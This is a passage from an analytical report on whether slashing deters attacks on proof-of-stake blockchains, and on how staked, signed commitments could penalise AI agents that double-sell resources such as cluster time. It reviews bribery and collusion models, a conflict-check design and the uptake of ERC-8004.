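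But there may have been little to deter. A single validator gains nothing from an ordinary double vote, and a coalition with a third of the stake would be attacking the value of its own coins. Double-signing also seems rare on networks with much weaker penalties. Solana had no automatic slashing, and by mid-2025 its community had not punished a single validator, according to Helius. The validator operator kjnodes publishes slashing records for networks built with Cosmos software. One network, with a 5% penalty, had 52 slashings for absence and none for double-signing by January 2025. Another, which listed its penalty as 0.0%, had six for absence and none for double-signing by March 2026. The 0.0% may be rounded, and two small networks are weak evidence, but the missing penalty evidently didn't lead to a wave of double-signing.

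Attackers may also choose methods that aren't slashable. *Bribers, Bribers on The Chain, Is Resisting All in Vain?* (2025) presents programs on Ethereum's ledger that bribe validators to manipulate which blocks the network accepts, without any of them committing a slashable offence. Such attacks wouldn't appear in the slashing statistics, so an absence of attacks there shows only that few people attacked by signing twice.

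The Pectra upgrade offers a rough test, since in May 2025 it cut the penalty for a lone offender by more than 90%. Rated's figures show 50 slashed validators in the year to June 2025 and 92 in the following year, or 53 without Ankr's 39, so the cut made no visible difference. This is some evidence that the old 1 ETH penalty wasn't deterring many lone attackers. We can't infer much about accidents from these figures, because operators don't plan accidents and may not have changed their precautions within a year. We also can't use the figures to judge the penalty for a large coalition, which Pectra left at the whole stake.

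No available data can settle whether slashing deters attacks. Ethereum's proof-of-stake chain has had slashing since it began in 2020, so there is no earlier period without it to compare, and a coalition that gave up its plans because of the penalty would leave no trace. Networks without slashing are a poor comparison because they differ from Ethereum in too many other ways, including how much an attacker could steal.

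The low number of attacks is even weaker evidence that slashing would deter AI agents. A validator usually gains nothing by double-voting alone, but an agent can profit from conflicting commitments, for example by selling a hotel's last room twice and collecting both payments. The better precedent is the proposer who robbed traders in 2023 despite the penalty.

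## Does slashing still work when the offenders control the ledger?

The slashing record can't show whether the penalty deters attacks, so defenders of slashing rely on economic models that compare the cost of an attack with its payoff. Most of these models assume that someone will carry out the penalty, but on a proof-of-stake ledger that job belongs to the validators, who may be the offenders.

### The price of a bribe

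Sreeram Kannan and Soubhik Deb argue for slashing in a16z crypto's *The cryptoeconomics of slashing* (2023). They analyze the bribery attack mentioned earlier, in which an outsider pays validators with a third of the stake to double-sign. Some networks have no slashing and trust validators to refuse the bribe because a successful attack would destroy the value of their coins. Kannan and Deb call this "token toxicity" and argue that it gives almost no protection.

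Suppose each validator has a stake of 32 coins and earns 1 coin for honest work. The briber promises anyone who double-signs 1.1 coins if the attack fails and 0.01 if it succeeds, payable in some other currency of equal value. At prices before the attack, a validator ends up with:

| | Attack fails | Attack succeeds |
|---|---|---|
| No slashing, refuses the bribe | 33 | 0 |
| No slashing, takes the bribe | 33.1 | 0.01 |
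| Slashing, refuses the bribe | 33 | 32 |
| Slashing, takes the bribe | 1.1 | 0.01 |

Without slashing, a validator earns slightly more by taking the bribe, whatever the others do, because its refusal alone won't save the currency. If every validator reasons this way, the attack succeeds and the briber pays only 0.01 coins per validator. With slashing, the briber has to cover the 32 coins each bribed validator would lose, so corrupting a third of the validators costs at least a third of all the stake.

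The 32 in the third row assumes that the currency keeps its value after a successful attack. *The case against slashing?* (2024), a reply on a cryptography blog, asks why token toxicity has disappeared from that half of the table. If the coins did become worthless, the 32 would be a 0, and the briber could promise 34 coins for a failed attack and 0.01 for a successful one. Taking the bribe would again be better in both columns, and a successful attack would again cost the briber almost nothing, although the briber would have to convince validators that it could pay them 34 coins each. The one-third figure therefore holds only if the currency keeps its value. A post on Polkadot's forum, *DAP staking changes significantly reduced Polkadot's security*, similarly argues that slashing nominators keeps honest validators in place when the coins keep their value.

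Slashing is most clearly useful when an attack would have little effect on the currency's price. EigenLayer lets people who have staked ETH pledge the same coins as security for other services. If these stakers cheat the users of one such service, the price of ETH will hardly move, so only slashing can make them lose money. The same is true of a hotel's AI agent with a stake in ETH, because double-selling a room wouldn't affect the price of ETH.

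### What an attacker can steal

The cost of an attack deters an attacker only if it exceeds the profit. *STAKESURE* starts from figures that look alarming. In June 2023, Ethereum had $33 billion at stake and $410 billion in assets on its ledger, so a third of the stake was worth $11 billion, a small fraction of the assets the stake protected.

Attackers can't assign themselves other people's coins, because honest nodes check every transaction and would reject the block. They can only reverse their own payments, which is profitable only if the recipient has handed over something that a change to the ledger can't recover, such as dollars from an exchange. If the rival branch appears late, people can also agree on which branch came first. The profit is therefore limited to what recipients hand over during the short period when the order is still in doubt. An exchange that waits until this period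 ends before paying out is safe.

Kannan and Deb also point out that burning slashed stake benefits everyone who holds the currency instead of the victims. STAKESURE would let people insure their transactions and pay their claims out of the slashed stake. *Now Is The Time For Deterrence* (Gramoli, 2025) describes Zero Loss Blockchain, which also reimburses victims from the assets of validators who lied. Compensation helps victims even when the attacker doesn't care about losing money, but neither scheme can pay out more than the network manages to seize.

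### Withdrawing before the evidence arrives

Controlling stake for a short time is cheap. If capital costs 3% a year, tying up a third of Ethereum's stake, about 12.6 million ETH, for a week costs only 7,300 ETH, so a serious deterrent has to come from what happens to that stake after the attack.

Budish, Lewis-Pye and Roughgarden (2024), in *The Economic Limits of Permissionless Consensus*, ask when a network can guarantee such a loss. They want every attack that makes honest users accept conflicting histories to cost the attackers part of their stake, while honest participants lose nothing. Whether this is possible depends on the network and on how many honest validators stay online:

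| Message delays | Honest validators | Attacker's share at which the guarantee becomes impossible |
|---|---|---|
| Known limit | May go offline | 1/2 |
| No known limit | Always online | 1/3 |
| Known limit | Always online | 2/3 |

If message delays have no known limit, the attackers in the split network described at the start can escape slashing. Once each honest group has finalized a different history, the dishonest validators ask to withdraw their stake. Neither honest group has seen any evidence against them, so both allow the withdrawals. By the time the groups can communicate again, the attackers have sold their coins, so even a collapse of the currency would come too late to hurt them. A longer unbonding period doesn't solve this, because the outage might last even longer.

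When honest validators may go offline, it is hard to tell who lied. Suppose two groups, X and Y, each hold half the resources. X secretly builds its own history as if Y had gone offline, and publishes it later. To a newcomer, it looks just as likely that Y did this to X. Any rule that punished X would therefore also punish X when it was honest and Y had built the secret history. The result also applies to proof of work.

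For the remaining case, Budish and colleagues design a protocol that guarantees slashing. It assumes that in an emergency honest validators can always reach one another, if necessary outside the network, within some known time, perhaps days or weeks. Withdrawals take longer than this. The protocol adds a third stage of voting to Tendermint, the design behind CometBFT, so that evidence spreads before the attackers can withdraw their stake. The honest validators then agree on a new starting state without the slashed stake.

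Slashing is guaranteed to take only a third of the total stake, because an attacker needs to double-sign with no more than that. A coalition with 40% of the stake would lose at least 83% of its stake, but one with 60% might lose only 56%.

Budish and colleagues see their results as a justification for Ethereum's slow withdrawals, though only large coalitions have to wait long.

### What the signatures can prove

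Slashing also needs proof of who was at fault, and not every voting protocol provides it. *BFT Protocol Forensics* (Sheng, Wang and colleagues, 2020) studied what investigators could prove from the messages honest validators received before two of them accepted conflicting results.

Suppose a network of 100 validators is safe as long as no more than 33 are dishonest. With the best protocols, one honest validator's records are enough to convict 34 offenders, provided that no more than 66 validators were dishonest. One version of the HotStuff protocol needs records from 34 honest validators. In Algorand's protocol, even the combined records of every honest validator wouldn't convict anyone.

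These differences come from details that affect neither speed nor ordinary security. In one version of the classic PBFT protocol, validators sign every message, while in another they partly use authentication codes, which the sender and recipient compute from a shared secret. The recipient knows the message is genuine but can't prove it to a third party, because the recipient could have produced the code too. Similarly, if an AI agent confirmed bookings over a secure connection without signing them, its customers couldn't prove to a third party what it had confirmed.

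Some protocols tolerate almost half of the validators being dishonest if messages arrive on time. Sheng and colleagues prove that no protocol of this kind can convict more than one offender.

Even the best evidence might convict only 34 of the 66 validators who took part in an offence. It also covers only conflicting results. Kannan and Deb note that no algorithm can prove that a validator is censoring transactions, or deliberately keeping them out of blocks. A missing transaction might simply not have reached the validator. Validators who censor the evidence against them therefore commit a second offence that can't be proven.

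### Recruiting accomplices without risk

A slashing penalty is a transaction, so it takes effect only when validators include it in a final block. Chung and Liu-Zhang built their objection on this. Under algorithmic slashing, "the enforcer is the defendant", whereas a bank that holds a borrower's collateral can seize it itself.

They define the monopoly threshold as the smallest share of the votes that lets a coalition both finalize any two conflicting blocks and decide which transactions get into blocks. If finality requires two thirds of the votes, a coalition with that share should meet the threshold, because it needs nobody else's signature. That is about twice the share needed to finalize conflicting blocks with the unwitting help of honest validators during an outage.

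Chung and Liu-Zhang describe an attack in which validators can recruit accomplices without the risk that slashing is supposed to create. Validators first register their willingness to attack in a public program on the ledger. Registering isn't double-signing, so it creates no evidence against them. If too few register by the deadline to reach the monopoly threshold, the plan lapses and nobody loses anything. If enough do, they sign two conflicting blocks, keep all slashing transactions out of the ledger, and withdraw their stakes.

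Suppose a validator has 32 ETH at stake and would gain 0.001 ETH from a successful attack. If the others who are willing to attack have registered, it faces one of two situations:

- The coalition falls short even with this validator. It gets nothing whether it registers or not.
- The coalition reaches the threshold with this validator. Registering earns it 0.001 ETH, and staying honest earns it nothing.

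Registering is never worse and sometimes better, however many others turn out to be willing, so the plan is a Nash equilibrium, meaning that no participant can do better by changing its own strategy alone. The size of the stake doesn't matter because nobody who follows the plan loses it. Raising the stake to 3,200 ETH or cutting the gain to a millionth of an ETH would not change the result.

A reward for reporting double-signers could tempt a member to betray the rest. Chung and Liu-Zhang therefore have every member post a separate deposit, and all members forfeit their deposits if the network slashes any of them. A member can't profit from betrayal if the deposit is at least as large as all the rewards that member could collect.

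This could be expensive in practice, because the proof requires each deposit to cover the rewards for reporting every other validator in the network. With 37.9 million ETH staked and Ethereum's reward of 1/4096, that is about 9,250 ETH each, even for someone who has staked only 32 ETH. Large staking companies could perhaps afford it, but small stakers couldn't. A higher reward would raise the deposit in proportion.

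A rule that never punishes honest validators can't punish registration itself if validators register through anonymous accounts, as they do in another version of the plan. The ledger then shows only that someone is willing to attack, and its records would look the same if the accused validator were honest and others had opened the accounts. Each account needs a deposit of at least twice the expected gain, to stop one validator from posing as several.

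### How far the result reaches

The proof shows that the attack is an equilibrium, but not that validators would choose it. Honesty is an equilibrium too, since a validator gains nothing by registering alone. The attack is risk-free only if everyone who registers follows through. The model assumes that honest validators never register, which rules out a sting in which they register, let the others sign, and then refuse to censor the evidence. If the real conspirators were too few to reach the threshold without them, they could lose their whole stakes.

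The model also makes the attack look easier than it would be by assuming that transactions cost nothing and arrive on time, that every participant sees the outcome of the registration at once, and that the currency's price doesn't fall. A public register showing that two thirds of the validators had announced an attack would probably start a panic before those validators could withdraw. If a validator stood to gain 0.001 ETH on a stake of 32 ETH, a price drop of 0.01% would be enough to turn that gain into a loss. Chung and Liu-Zhang acknowledge that their model is idealized and leaves out token toxicity, and they accept that slashing may still be useful against careless operators.

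Chung and Liu-Zhang's result is compatible with the protocol of Budish and colleagues, which works only while attackers hold less than two thirds of the stake, so that every final block needs some honest votes. Budish and colleagues also start with a coalition that already exists and show how it can exploit network delays, whereas Chung and Liu-Zhang explain how one might form, and their attack needs no delays. The result conflicts more directly with Kannan and Deb's, because the one-third figure assumes that an honest branch survives on which the network slashes the bribed validators.

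### The wider case against slashing

IOG's *To slash or not to slash* argues that slashing can make a network less secure. IOG develops Cardano, which has no slashing, so it is defending its own design. The paper puts the limit of algorithmic slashing at half the stake, since a majority can keep evidence off the ledger. Budish and colleagues found the same limit for networks where honest validators may go offline. They reached a limit of two thirds only by assuming that all honest validators stay online, which Ethereum encourages through its inactivity leak.

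IOG also objects that the risk of slashing discourages people from staking, which leaves less stake for an attacker to outweigh. In September 2024, about 28% of all ETH was staked, compared with 58% of Cardano's currency. However, Cardano neither slashes nor locks stakes, so this comparison can't separate the two effects. The cost of an attack also depends on the value of the stake, not on its share of the currency. IOG adds that locking stakes favours large professional operators, since owners who lock up their coins have to trust someone to run a validator reliably.

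But IOG concedes that slashing helps protocols that an attacker with a third of the stake can break, including Ethereum's finality. It also accepts that slashing can be useful against bribery and in restaking. The disagreement is therefore narrower than its article's title suggests.

The main reply to Chung and Liu-Zhang is social slashing, in which the community restarts the network from a point before the attack without the attackers' stake. This is possible even if the coalition keeps the evidence off the ledger, because anyone can check the conflicting signatures. Kannan and Deb argue that a credible threat of social slashing deters attackers as effectively as automatic slashing does. Chung and Liu-Zhang agree that social slashing may be the only effective remedy. But a restart can't recover dollars that an exchange has already paid out, and it may cancel innocent people's transactions.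 It is also much harder to justify against validators who only censored, because newcomers can't tell whether the accusation was true.

### A separate enforcer for AI agents

Suppose a hotel company stakes €500 on Ethereum and its agent sells the same room to buyers X and Y. The company has no vote on whether the evidence gets into a block, and the validators gain nothing by protecting the company. Kannan and Deb make the same point about restaking, where the underlying ledger can still slash a participant even if that participant holds all the stake behind a service.

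Bribing the validators to leave out the evidence would not be worth the effort to save €500. Even if the company bribed 99% of them, an honest validator would propose a block about every 20 minutes and could include the evidence. The bribed validators would then have to reject that block together, which IOG estimates would take a majority of the stake, or about 19 million ETH.

The objection applies in full if the agents' operators run the ledger themselves. Suppose ten hotel companies share a ledger, each has a tenth of the votes, and a block needs two thirds to pass. Four of the companies have double-sold rooms. They can keep the evidence off the ledger by refusing to vote for any block that contains it, since that block then gets at most six votes out of ten and fails. They don't need to reach the monopoly threshold, because they don't need to finalize conflicting blocks. The other six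 can respond only by rejecting every block that leaves the evidence out, which would stop the ledger.

Companies might build a ledger they control themselves because it would be cheaper and faster than a public one. Slashing could still work there for disputes with a single offender. The risk that operators block a penalty is greatest when a fault in a widely used agent makes several of them liable at once, because they then share an interest in blocking it.

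A small public ledger has a similar weakness. If a faulty update exposed operators to $50 million in penalties, they might offer validators a large part of that sum to ignore the evidence until the stakes unlocked. Kannan and Deb's minimum price wouldn't apply, because validators can't be slashed for censorship, so the bribe wouldn't have to replace their stakes. Enforcing the penalties would depend more on how many independent validators would have to accept the bribe than on how much the validators had locked up.

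A separate enforcer also doesn't prevent an operator from withdrawing its deposit early. X and Y don't know each other and may not compare their commitments until they both arrive on 3 June, so the delay that Budish and colleagues treat as a network failure is normal here. If the company can withdraw its €500 in May, even honest validators will have no deposit left to slash.

Enforcement can also come from outside the ledger. Gramoli reports that the blockchain Redbelly requires users to prove their real-world identity before joining. If X and Y know which company runs the agent, they can take the two signatures to court even if the validators ignored those signatures.

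## How would a staked commitment by an AI agent work?

Suppose a company rents out a computing cluster, a group of linked machines, by the hour. Its AI agent sells exclusive use of the cluster from 14:00 to 16:00 on 12 November. The buyers are other companies' agents. A sale takes seconds, and two buyers who don't know about each other may want the same hours. The company locks a stake on Ethereum, where it can't control which evidence gets into a block, and its agent signs every promise in a fixed format.

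### The signed commitment

Buyer X receives this:

```
agent key     A
deposit       Ethereum, contract D
resource      cluster-7
time          12 Nov, 14:00-16:00 UTC
exclusive     yes
buyer         X
number        418
valid from    12 Nov, 09:00 UTC
expiry        12 Nov, 16:00 UTC
terms         fingerprint of the price and other details
signature     by key A, covering every line above
```

The agent key identifies the signer. The deposit line ties the commitment to one stake on one ledger, so a commitment from a test run can't count against the real deposit. Cosmos votes similarly include the name of their network.

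A context consists of a resource and a time. The company sells whole hours, so each hour of cluster-7 is a separate context that allows one exclusive buyer. X's purchase covers two contexts, the hours starting at 14:00 and 15:00. If the agent also sold 15:00 to 17:00 to buyer Y, the two commitments would conflict because both include the hour starting at 15:00, even though their start and end times differ.

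An exclusive sale conflicts with any other sale of the same hour, including a shared one. Two shared sales don't conflict, but shared sales can add up to more than the available capacity. If a cluster has 100 processors and the agent promises 40 to each of three buyers, any two of these promises fit, but all three together don't. Proving that the agent oversold takes the three signed promises and a signed statement of the cluster's capacity. *ECO/CPO-DAG* (2026), a design for supply chains, includes a check of this kind for quantities that one company has signed for.

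The validity dates let the agent make temporary offers. If X wants ten minutes to decide, the agent can sign a hold that is valid from 09:00 to 09:10, and then sign a commitment to Y that is valid from 09:10. The two don't conflict because they never apply at the same time. The agent could write a false start time, but Y can read it and refuse a commitment that isn't valid yet. X should also refuse to pay for a commitment that expires before the session ends.

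Each commitment has a number, one higher than the last. If the agent corrects the price it offered X, the commitment with the higher number replaces the earlier one. A gap in the numbers also makes a missing commitment easier to notice.

The format can't stop the company from listing the same cluster under a second key, B, with a separate deposit. The company could then sell the session to X with one key and to Y with the other, and never sign a conflicting pair. Validators gain nothing from doing this, because each key they add needs its own stake and has its own votes. Buyers of cluster time need a reliable record that assigns cluster-7 to key A alone. *Infrastructure for AI Agents* (Chan, Wei and colleagues, 2025) proposes "identity binding", which links an agent to a legally recognised person or company. That could reveal that one company owns both keys, but someone would still have to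 establish that both keys are selling the same machines.

### The deposit and the evidence check

Chung and Liu-Zhang divide slashing into three procedures, which generate evidence, verify it and apply the penalty. For the cluster, generating evidence only means putting two commitments into one message. The verification could look like this:

```
function is_conflict(a, b):
    if not (valid_signature(a) and valid_signature(b)):
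        return false
    if a.agent_key != b.agent_key or a.deposit != b.deposit:
        return false

    same_hours  = a.resource == b.resource
                  and a.start < b.end and b.start < a.end
    both_valid  = a.valid_from < b.expiry and b.valid_from < a.expiry
    two_buyers  = a.buyer != b.buyer and (a.exclusive or b.exclusive)
    same_number = a.number == b.number and a != b

    return (same_hours and both_valid and two_buyers) or same_number
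```

An agent that repeats a task might accidentally sign two differently worded commitments to the same buyer. The function ignores these if they have different numbers. It penalizes reused numbers because otherwise the agent could hide a second sale by numbering both commitments 418.

The deposit contract is a program on the ledger that holds the money and runs this check. The company pays in $2,000 and sets a release time of 16:00 on 19 November, which it can postpone but not bring forward. The contract accepts evidence until it releases the money. X therefore has a challenge period of seven days after the session to find a conflicting commitment, and should refuse to buy if the release time is any earlier. A contract that let the company withdraw on request would be harder to design, because the agent signs its commitments in private and the contract has no record of which ones are still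 open.

If the check returns "true", the contract burns half the deposit and pays a quarter to each of the two buyers. Perhaps only one of them lost the session, but the contract pays both because the ledger doesn't record who used the cluster. Since the money goes to the buyers named in the evidence, nobody gains by copying another person's report.

The contract burns half because the company can pose as a buyer. If it expects to be exposed, it could sign conflicting commitments to two accounts of its own and submit them before X and Y act. It would recover $1,000, and the real buyers would get nothing. The company is certain to lose only the burned half, so a cautious buyer should count only that half as a deterrent.

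### One buyer, then two

In an honest sale, X's agent asks at 09:00 for the session. The signing guard, the small program that holds the company's key, finds no earlier commitment for those hours and signs commitment number 418. X's agent checks the signature, the deposit and the release time, and pays $300. At 09:05, Y asks for the same hours and the guard rejects the request. X uses the cluster, nobody submits evidence of a conflicting commitment, and on 19 November the company can take back its $2,000 or leave it in place for later sales. The stake has cost the company only what the $2,000 could have earned elsewhere.

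Now suppose the company has switched off the guard's check. At 09:05 the agent signs number 419, which promises the same session to Y for $350. Y's agent runs the same checks as X's did, and they all pass because the sale to X did not change the ledger. At 14:00, X logs in and Y gets an error message. Y posts its commitment on a public board, X's agent finds it there, and X sends both commitments to the contract.

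The two commitments have the same key, deposit and cluster, overlapping hours and validity dates, and different buyers, so the contract burns $1,000 and pays X and Y $500 each. The company has collected $650 and lost $2,000, leaving it $1,350 worse off than if it had left the cluster idle.

The penalty depends on X and Y finding each other. The company could instead give the session to Y, who paid more, refund X and blame a broken cooling system. It would gain $50 by switching buyers, and X would have only one signature and no way to check the excuse.

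### Why it is harder to catch an agent than a validator

A validator's vote counts only once other validators receive it, and they relay votes to one another, so at least one of them usually receives both of two conflicting votes. A promise to buyer X takes effect as soon as X receives it. X doesn't need to show it to anyone, and may want to keep it secret because it reveals when X runs large jobs and what X pays for them. The double sale can be proved only if someone has both messages.

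*Cooperative AI via Decentralized Commitment Devices* (Sun, Stephenson and colleagues, 2023) describes a similar weakness in mediators, intermediaries that vouch to AI agents for how other agents work. A mediator risks nothing by taking bribes to misreport how an agent works, because no single agent has evidence of the cheating.

If only one double sale in ten is detected, the expected penalty is $200, which is less than the $350 that Y paid. The company could deposit more, but better detection would raise the expected penalty without a larger deposit.

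### A shared log

Buyers could agree to accept only commitments that appear in a shared log, a public list that anyone can add to but nobody can edit. The agent enters its commitment to X, and X pays after seeing the entry. When the agent offers the same hours to Y, Y's agent searches the log for cluster-7 at 14:00, finds the earlier entry and declines. The log thus prevents the double sale without the deposit, which matters only for buyers who don't check the log or who pay before their entry's position in it is final.

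The log's operator could equivocate by showing X and Y different versions, which is why Ruffing and colleagues wanted such operators to post deposits of their own. Keeping the log on a public blockchain makes this much harder but slows the sale. On Ethereum, a block takes at least two epochs, about 13 minutes, to become final. For a $300 session, buyers might accept the entry once it appears in a block, without waiting for that block to become final.

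The cost of log entries is less of an obstacle. *Can Trustless Agents Be Trusted?* (Xiong, Li and colleagues, 2026) found that the median cost of manipulating an AI agent's public rating was 5.5 cents on Ethereum and less than half a cent on two cheaper networks. A log entry of similar size should cost about as much.

Privacy is a bigger problem, because Y can spot a conflict only if the log shows which hours the agent has sold. Replacing "cluster-7, 14:00" with a fingerprint wouldn't hide much. There are few clusters and few hours, so a competitor could calculate every possible fingerprint and look for matches. The log can still hide the buyer and the price. *ECO/CPO-DAG* similarly keeps the contents of signed claims hidden until a challenge forces the signer to reveal the minimum needed.

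A log also has to be searchable. *Trust Without Trusting* (Kroehl, 2026) describes MolTrust, a system running since March 2026. Both parties to an interaction sign a record of it, and the system posts a combined fingerprint of many records on Base, a blockchain built on top of Ethereum. The fingerprint can later prove that a record existed by a certain date. But Y can't find X's purchase in a combined fingerprint, so Y would still need access to the records.

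### Buyers who exchange what they hold

Buyers can instead pay immediately and compare commitments afterwards, as the bus company in Ruffing and colleagues' example does at night. Each buyer sends a copy to a monitoring service, which looks for conflicts. The sale goes ahead without delay and the commitments stay off the public ledger, but Y learns of the conflict too late to book another cluster.

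Detecting a double sale also requires both buyers to report their purchases. If each buyer independently reports half of its purchases to the same service, the service receives both reports of a double sale only a quarter of the time. Even if buyers report 80%, more than a third of double sales go undetected. Competing services would detect even fewer unless they shared their records.

A service that has received commitments numbered 417, 418 and 420 can tell that 419 is missing and ask the company for it. A refusal proves nothing, since the company may be protecting a customer's privacy, but buyers could avoid agents with many gaps in their numbering.

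The payout gives buyers a reason to report. X got the session it paid for and might not care about Y, but it can earn $500 if the service finds a conflict. However, the company would pay up to $2,000 to keep the evidence off the ledger, while X and Y together receive only $1,000 for submitting it, so all three would prefer a private settlement between those amounts. A settlement above $1,000 would still deter the company, because it would cost far more than the $350 the company made from the second sale, but later buyers would never hear about the offence.

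### When the ledger can refuse the second sale

The ledger can also hold the right to use the cluster. The company creates a token for each hour. Each token is an entry on the ledger with exactly one owner, and the cluster admits whoever owns the token for the current hour. X pays $300 and receives the tokens for 14:00 and 15:00 in a single transaction, so neither side has to go first. If the agent then tries to sell them to Y, the transaction fails because the agent no longer owns them.

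As with the hotel's booking ledger, prevention works better than a penalty. Y finds out at 09:05, when there is still time to book another cluster, and the company doesn't have to lock up $2,000. Validators need slashing because their votes create the ledger, so no ledger yet exists to reject the second vote. An agent that sells cluster time can use an existing ledger. A penalty for double-selling is mostly unnecessary for anything that can be a token on a ledger both buyers use.

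The stake still has some uses, such as discouraging the company from creating two sets of tokens for the same cluster, perhaps on different ledgers, and selling one set to X and the other to Y. The company could sign a staked commitment that names the only valid set. This reduces the number of contexts from one per hour to one per cluster, and the commitment is easy to monitor because every buyer has to read it.

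A stake is also useful when buyers can't wait for the ledger or when no ledger can hold the thing promised. For example, an agent might promise a client not to advise the client's opponent in a negotiation, then promise the opponent not to advise the client. No token changes hands, but two standard commitments would expose the conflict.

Unlike private sales, token sales can also be exploited by whoever orders the transactions in a block. Sun and colleagues explain that this party can often see the transactions first and insert one of their own. If Y offers $350 for a session priced at $300, the block's producer could buy the tokens and resell them to Y for $350. The session would still have only one buyer, but the producer would take part of the gain.

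A token doesn't control the machines, either. If the company owns the access system, it can let in someone without a token or shut everyone out, all without signing a second, conflicting commitment that could be used as proof.

### Proposals for commitment devices

Chan and colleagues define commitment devices as mechanisms that can enforce commitments, such as escrow payments and legal contracts. They expect software devices to be more useful for agents in the short term than legal threats, because it's unclear how reliably language models respond to threats. Existing ledger programs need little adaptation. Agent A can publish a program that pays agent B under certain conditions, and B can read it before relying on it.

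Chan and colleagues also consider larger agreements. Agents could fund a project on the condition that enough others contribute, or AI-run companies could agree not to build systems above some level of capability without safeguards, as long as their competitors do the same. Everyone bound by these agreements can see them, whereas X and Y each have a separate agreement with the company and don't know about the other's.

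Chan and colleagues see a lack of information as the main limit. An agreement about a building may depend on its physical condition, which a ledger program can't check without a reliable data source. They also warn that an agent may misunderstand its user and commit money to something the user doesn't want, and that agents may use commitments to cooperate at other people's expense. For example, rival cluster owners could use staked promises to keep their prices high.

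Sun and colleagues describe two ways to make a commitment reliable. Cryptographic proofs can show in advance that an agent will run the program it promised to run. The alternative, which they call "optimistic", is to let the agent act, monitor it and penalize it if it breaks its commitment. Slashing is an optimistic method. Most real systems in 2023 were optimistic, because the proofs worked only for small models such as GPT-2 and made them 10 to 20 times slower.

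They object that penalties fail when the possible gain is occasionally enormous. They mention a $20 million loss from such an imbalance, probably the 2023 attack in which a proposer signed two blocks. The cluster company can lose at most $2,000, but a buyer facing a deadline might pay $10,000 for the session. A token would still block that second sale, because its protection doesn't depend on the price.

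*Inter-Agent Trust Models* (Hu and Rong, 2025) compares six ways for agents to establish trust: Brief, Claim, Proof, Stake, Reputation and Constraint. A summary under the same title in Agent Communications Vault describes Proof as cryptographic verification and Stake as economic collateral. The cluster commitment combines these two, since signatures prove the offence and the penalty is taken from the deposit. A token that can have only one owner is closer to Constraint.

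*ECO/CPO-DAG* comes closest to the cluster design, although it deals with goods in a supply chain. Companies post a bond and sign claims about where goods are and what condition they are in. If one company signs two claims that can't both be true, such as placing a shipment in two ports at the same time, it can lose the bond automatically. If two companies' claims contradict each other, the signatures alone don't establish which one lied, so people decide the case. According to the paper, this leaves many disputes outside automatic slashing, and much of the proposal's value lies in producing evidence that people can check and use elsewhere.

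### ERC-8004 and its validation registry

The most widely used standard in this area is ERC-8004, which De Rossi, Crapis and Ellis (2025), in *ERC-8004*, proposed for Ethereum in August 2025. It defines three public registries:

- The **identity registry** gives each agent a number and a link to a file that describes its services.
- The **reputation registry** stores clients' ratings.
- The **validation registry** records checks of an agent's work. The agent's owner names a validator and supplies a fingerprint of the data, and the validator answers with a score from 0 to 100.

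A "validator" here is anyone who checks an agent's work, whether or not they vote on blocks. The standard suggests several methods of checking, including cryptographic proofs, secure hardware and "stake-secured re-execution", in which people who have locked up money run the agent's job again and compare the results. That stake encourages the checkers to be honest, but it doesn't penalize the agent for breaking a promise.

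A developer could turn the cluster's conflict check into a validation program that returns 0 for a conflicting pair. But under the later text of the standard that Ethereum publishes, only the agent's owner or an authorized operator may request a validation. X couldn't use the registry to accuse the company, and a company that had sold the session twice wouldn't request one. The standard also leaves penalties to the separate systems that carry out validations, so X and Y would still need the deposit contract, which can accept evidence from anyone.

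Xiong and colleagues studied the standard's use on Ethereum, Base and BNB Smart Chain from its launch in January 2026 to 13 May. They counted 173,473 registered agents, but most were placeholders. Only about 12,000 had a valid description file and at least one live service (3% of those on Ethereum, 4% on BNB Smart Chain and 15% on Base). The validation registry had no confirmed deployment on any of the three main networks.

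The ratings were no substitute. Xiong and colleagues flagged between 59% and 91% of reviewers, depending on the network, as probably working together under multiple identities. On Base, removing their reviews left 87% of the rated agents with no valid feedback. A bad rating from X would therefore have little effect, since the company could post enough fake positive reviews to offset it for a few cents each.

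Agents are also easy to register in bulk. On Ethereum, 446 transactions created 15,607 of the 32,343 agents. A company that lost its deposit under one identity could register another immediately, so an ERC-8004 number doesn't solve the problem of the second key.

### What is running now

The standard has spread since May, but there is little sign of the validation registry on main networks. QuickNode's *Contract addresses + ABIs*, last updated in April, described the registry as pending on main networks and running only on test networks while a working group finished the procedure for secure hardware. In June, a deployment on the 0G network was added to the official code repository. It consists of the identity and reputation registries, according to 0G Labs (2026). The undated documentation for Monad, another network, lists the validation registry as "coming soon".

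One exception is a version for Stacks, a network connected to Bitcoin. The project page for aibtcdev's *ERC-8004 Stacks Contracts* (2025) lists a validation registry on the Stacks main network. The registry stores requests and responses from third parties, but the page does not describe any deposits or slashing.

Registrations have grown much faster than usable agents. In October 2026, the data service ASPERN counted 941,317 registrations, and 22% of them had a readable description. ASPERN's figures aren't directly comparable with Xiong and colleagues' figures, because they seem to cover more networks and because a readable description doesn't mean that the agent works. In the same month, Ethereum's repository added two more draft standards for agents. EconoTimes' *Ethereum Repository Adds Two Draft Proposals for AI Agent Standards* reports that one covers group decisions and the other covers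 links to skills, tasks and identities on the ledger.

Some developers have built slashing for agents, but it penalizes bad work rather than conflicting commitments. In the *ERC-8004* discussion thread, the makers of AgentChain describe a system in which an agent locks up a bond before doing a calculation for a client. Anyone can dispute the result within 24 hours, or 48 if the network is busy. The two sides then repeatedly narrow down where they disagree, which takes 11 rounds for a calculation of four billion steps. The ledger checks the single step that remains, and the loser forfeits its bond. This works for calculations that produce the same result every time. It wouldn't help Y, because the company could have sold the session twice without making a calculation error.

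AgentBond, described in the same thread, gives an agent's deposit to the client when the agent fails to do a job. If the agent and client disagree, three reviewers look at the request and the output, and two votes decide the case. These descriptions come from the developers themselves. AgentBond's contracts and AgentChain's connection to ERC-8004 were on test networks, where the coins have no real value.

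MolTrust operates on a main network, but Kroehl writes that it only verifies and records what agents do, leaving each business to decide how to respond. No live system appears to slash an AI agent for signing conflicting commitments. Ledgers already run deposit contracts, and the conflict check is simpler than AgentChain's disputes, so technology is not the main obstacle. Demand for such slashing may be low while so few registered agents offer a working service, and sellers whose goods can be tokens have a better option.

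## Which broken promises leave no proof of conflict?

Suppose the cluster company sells the session on 12 November only once, to buyer X. At 14:00 X tries to log in and the cluster doesn't respond. Proving a conflict takes two incompatible signed commitments, and X holds only one. That signature can't prove whether the company provided the session, so the company keeps its $2,000 deposit.

The company could fail its buyers in at least six ways:

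| Failure | Example | Do signatures alone prove it? |
|---|---|---|
| Contradiction in a fixed format | The agent signs exclusive commitments to X and Y for the hour starting at 14:00. | Yes |
| Contradiction in ordinary language | It tells X "the big machine is yours all afternoon" and Y "nobody else will be on cluster-7 after two". | No, only that it signed both messages |
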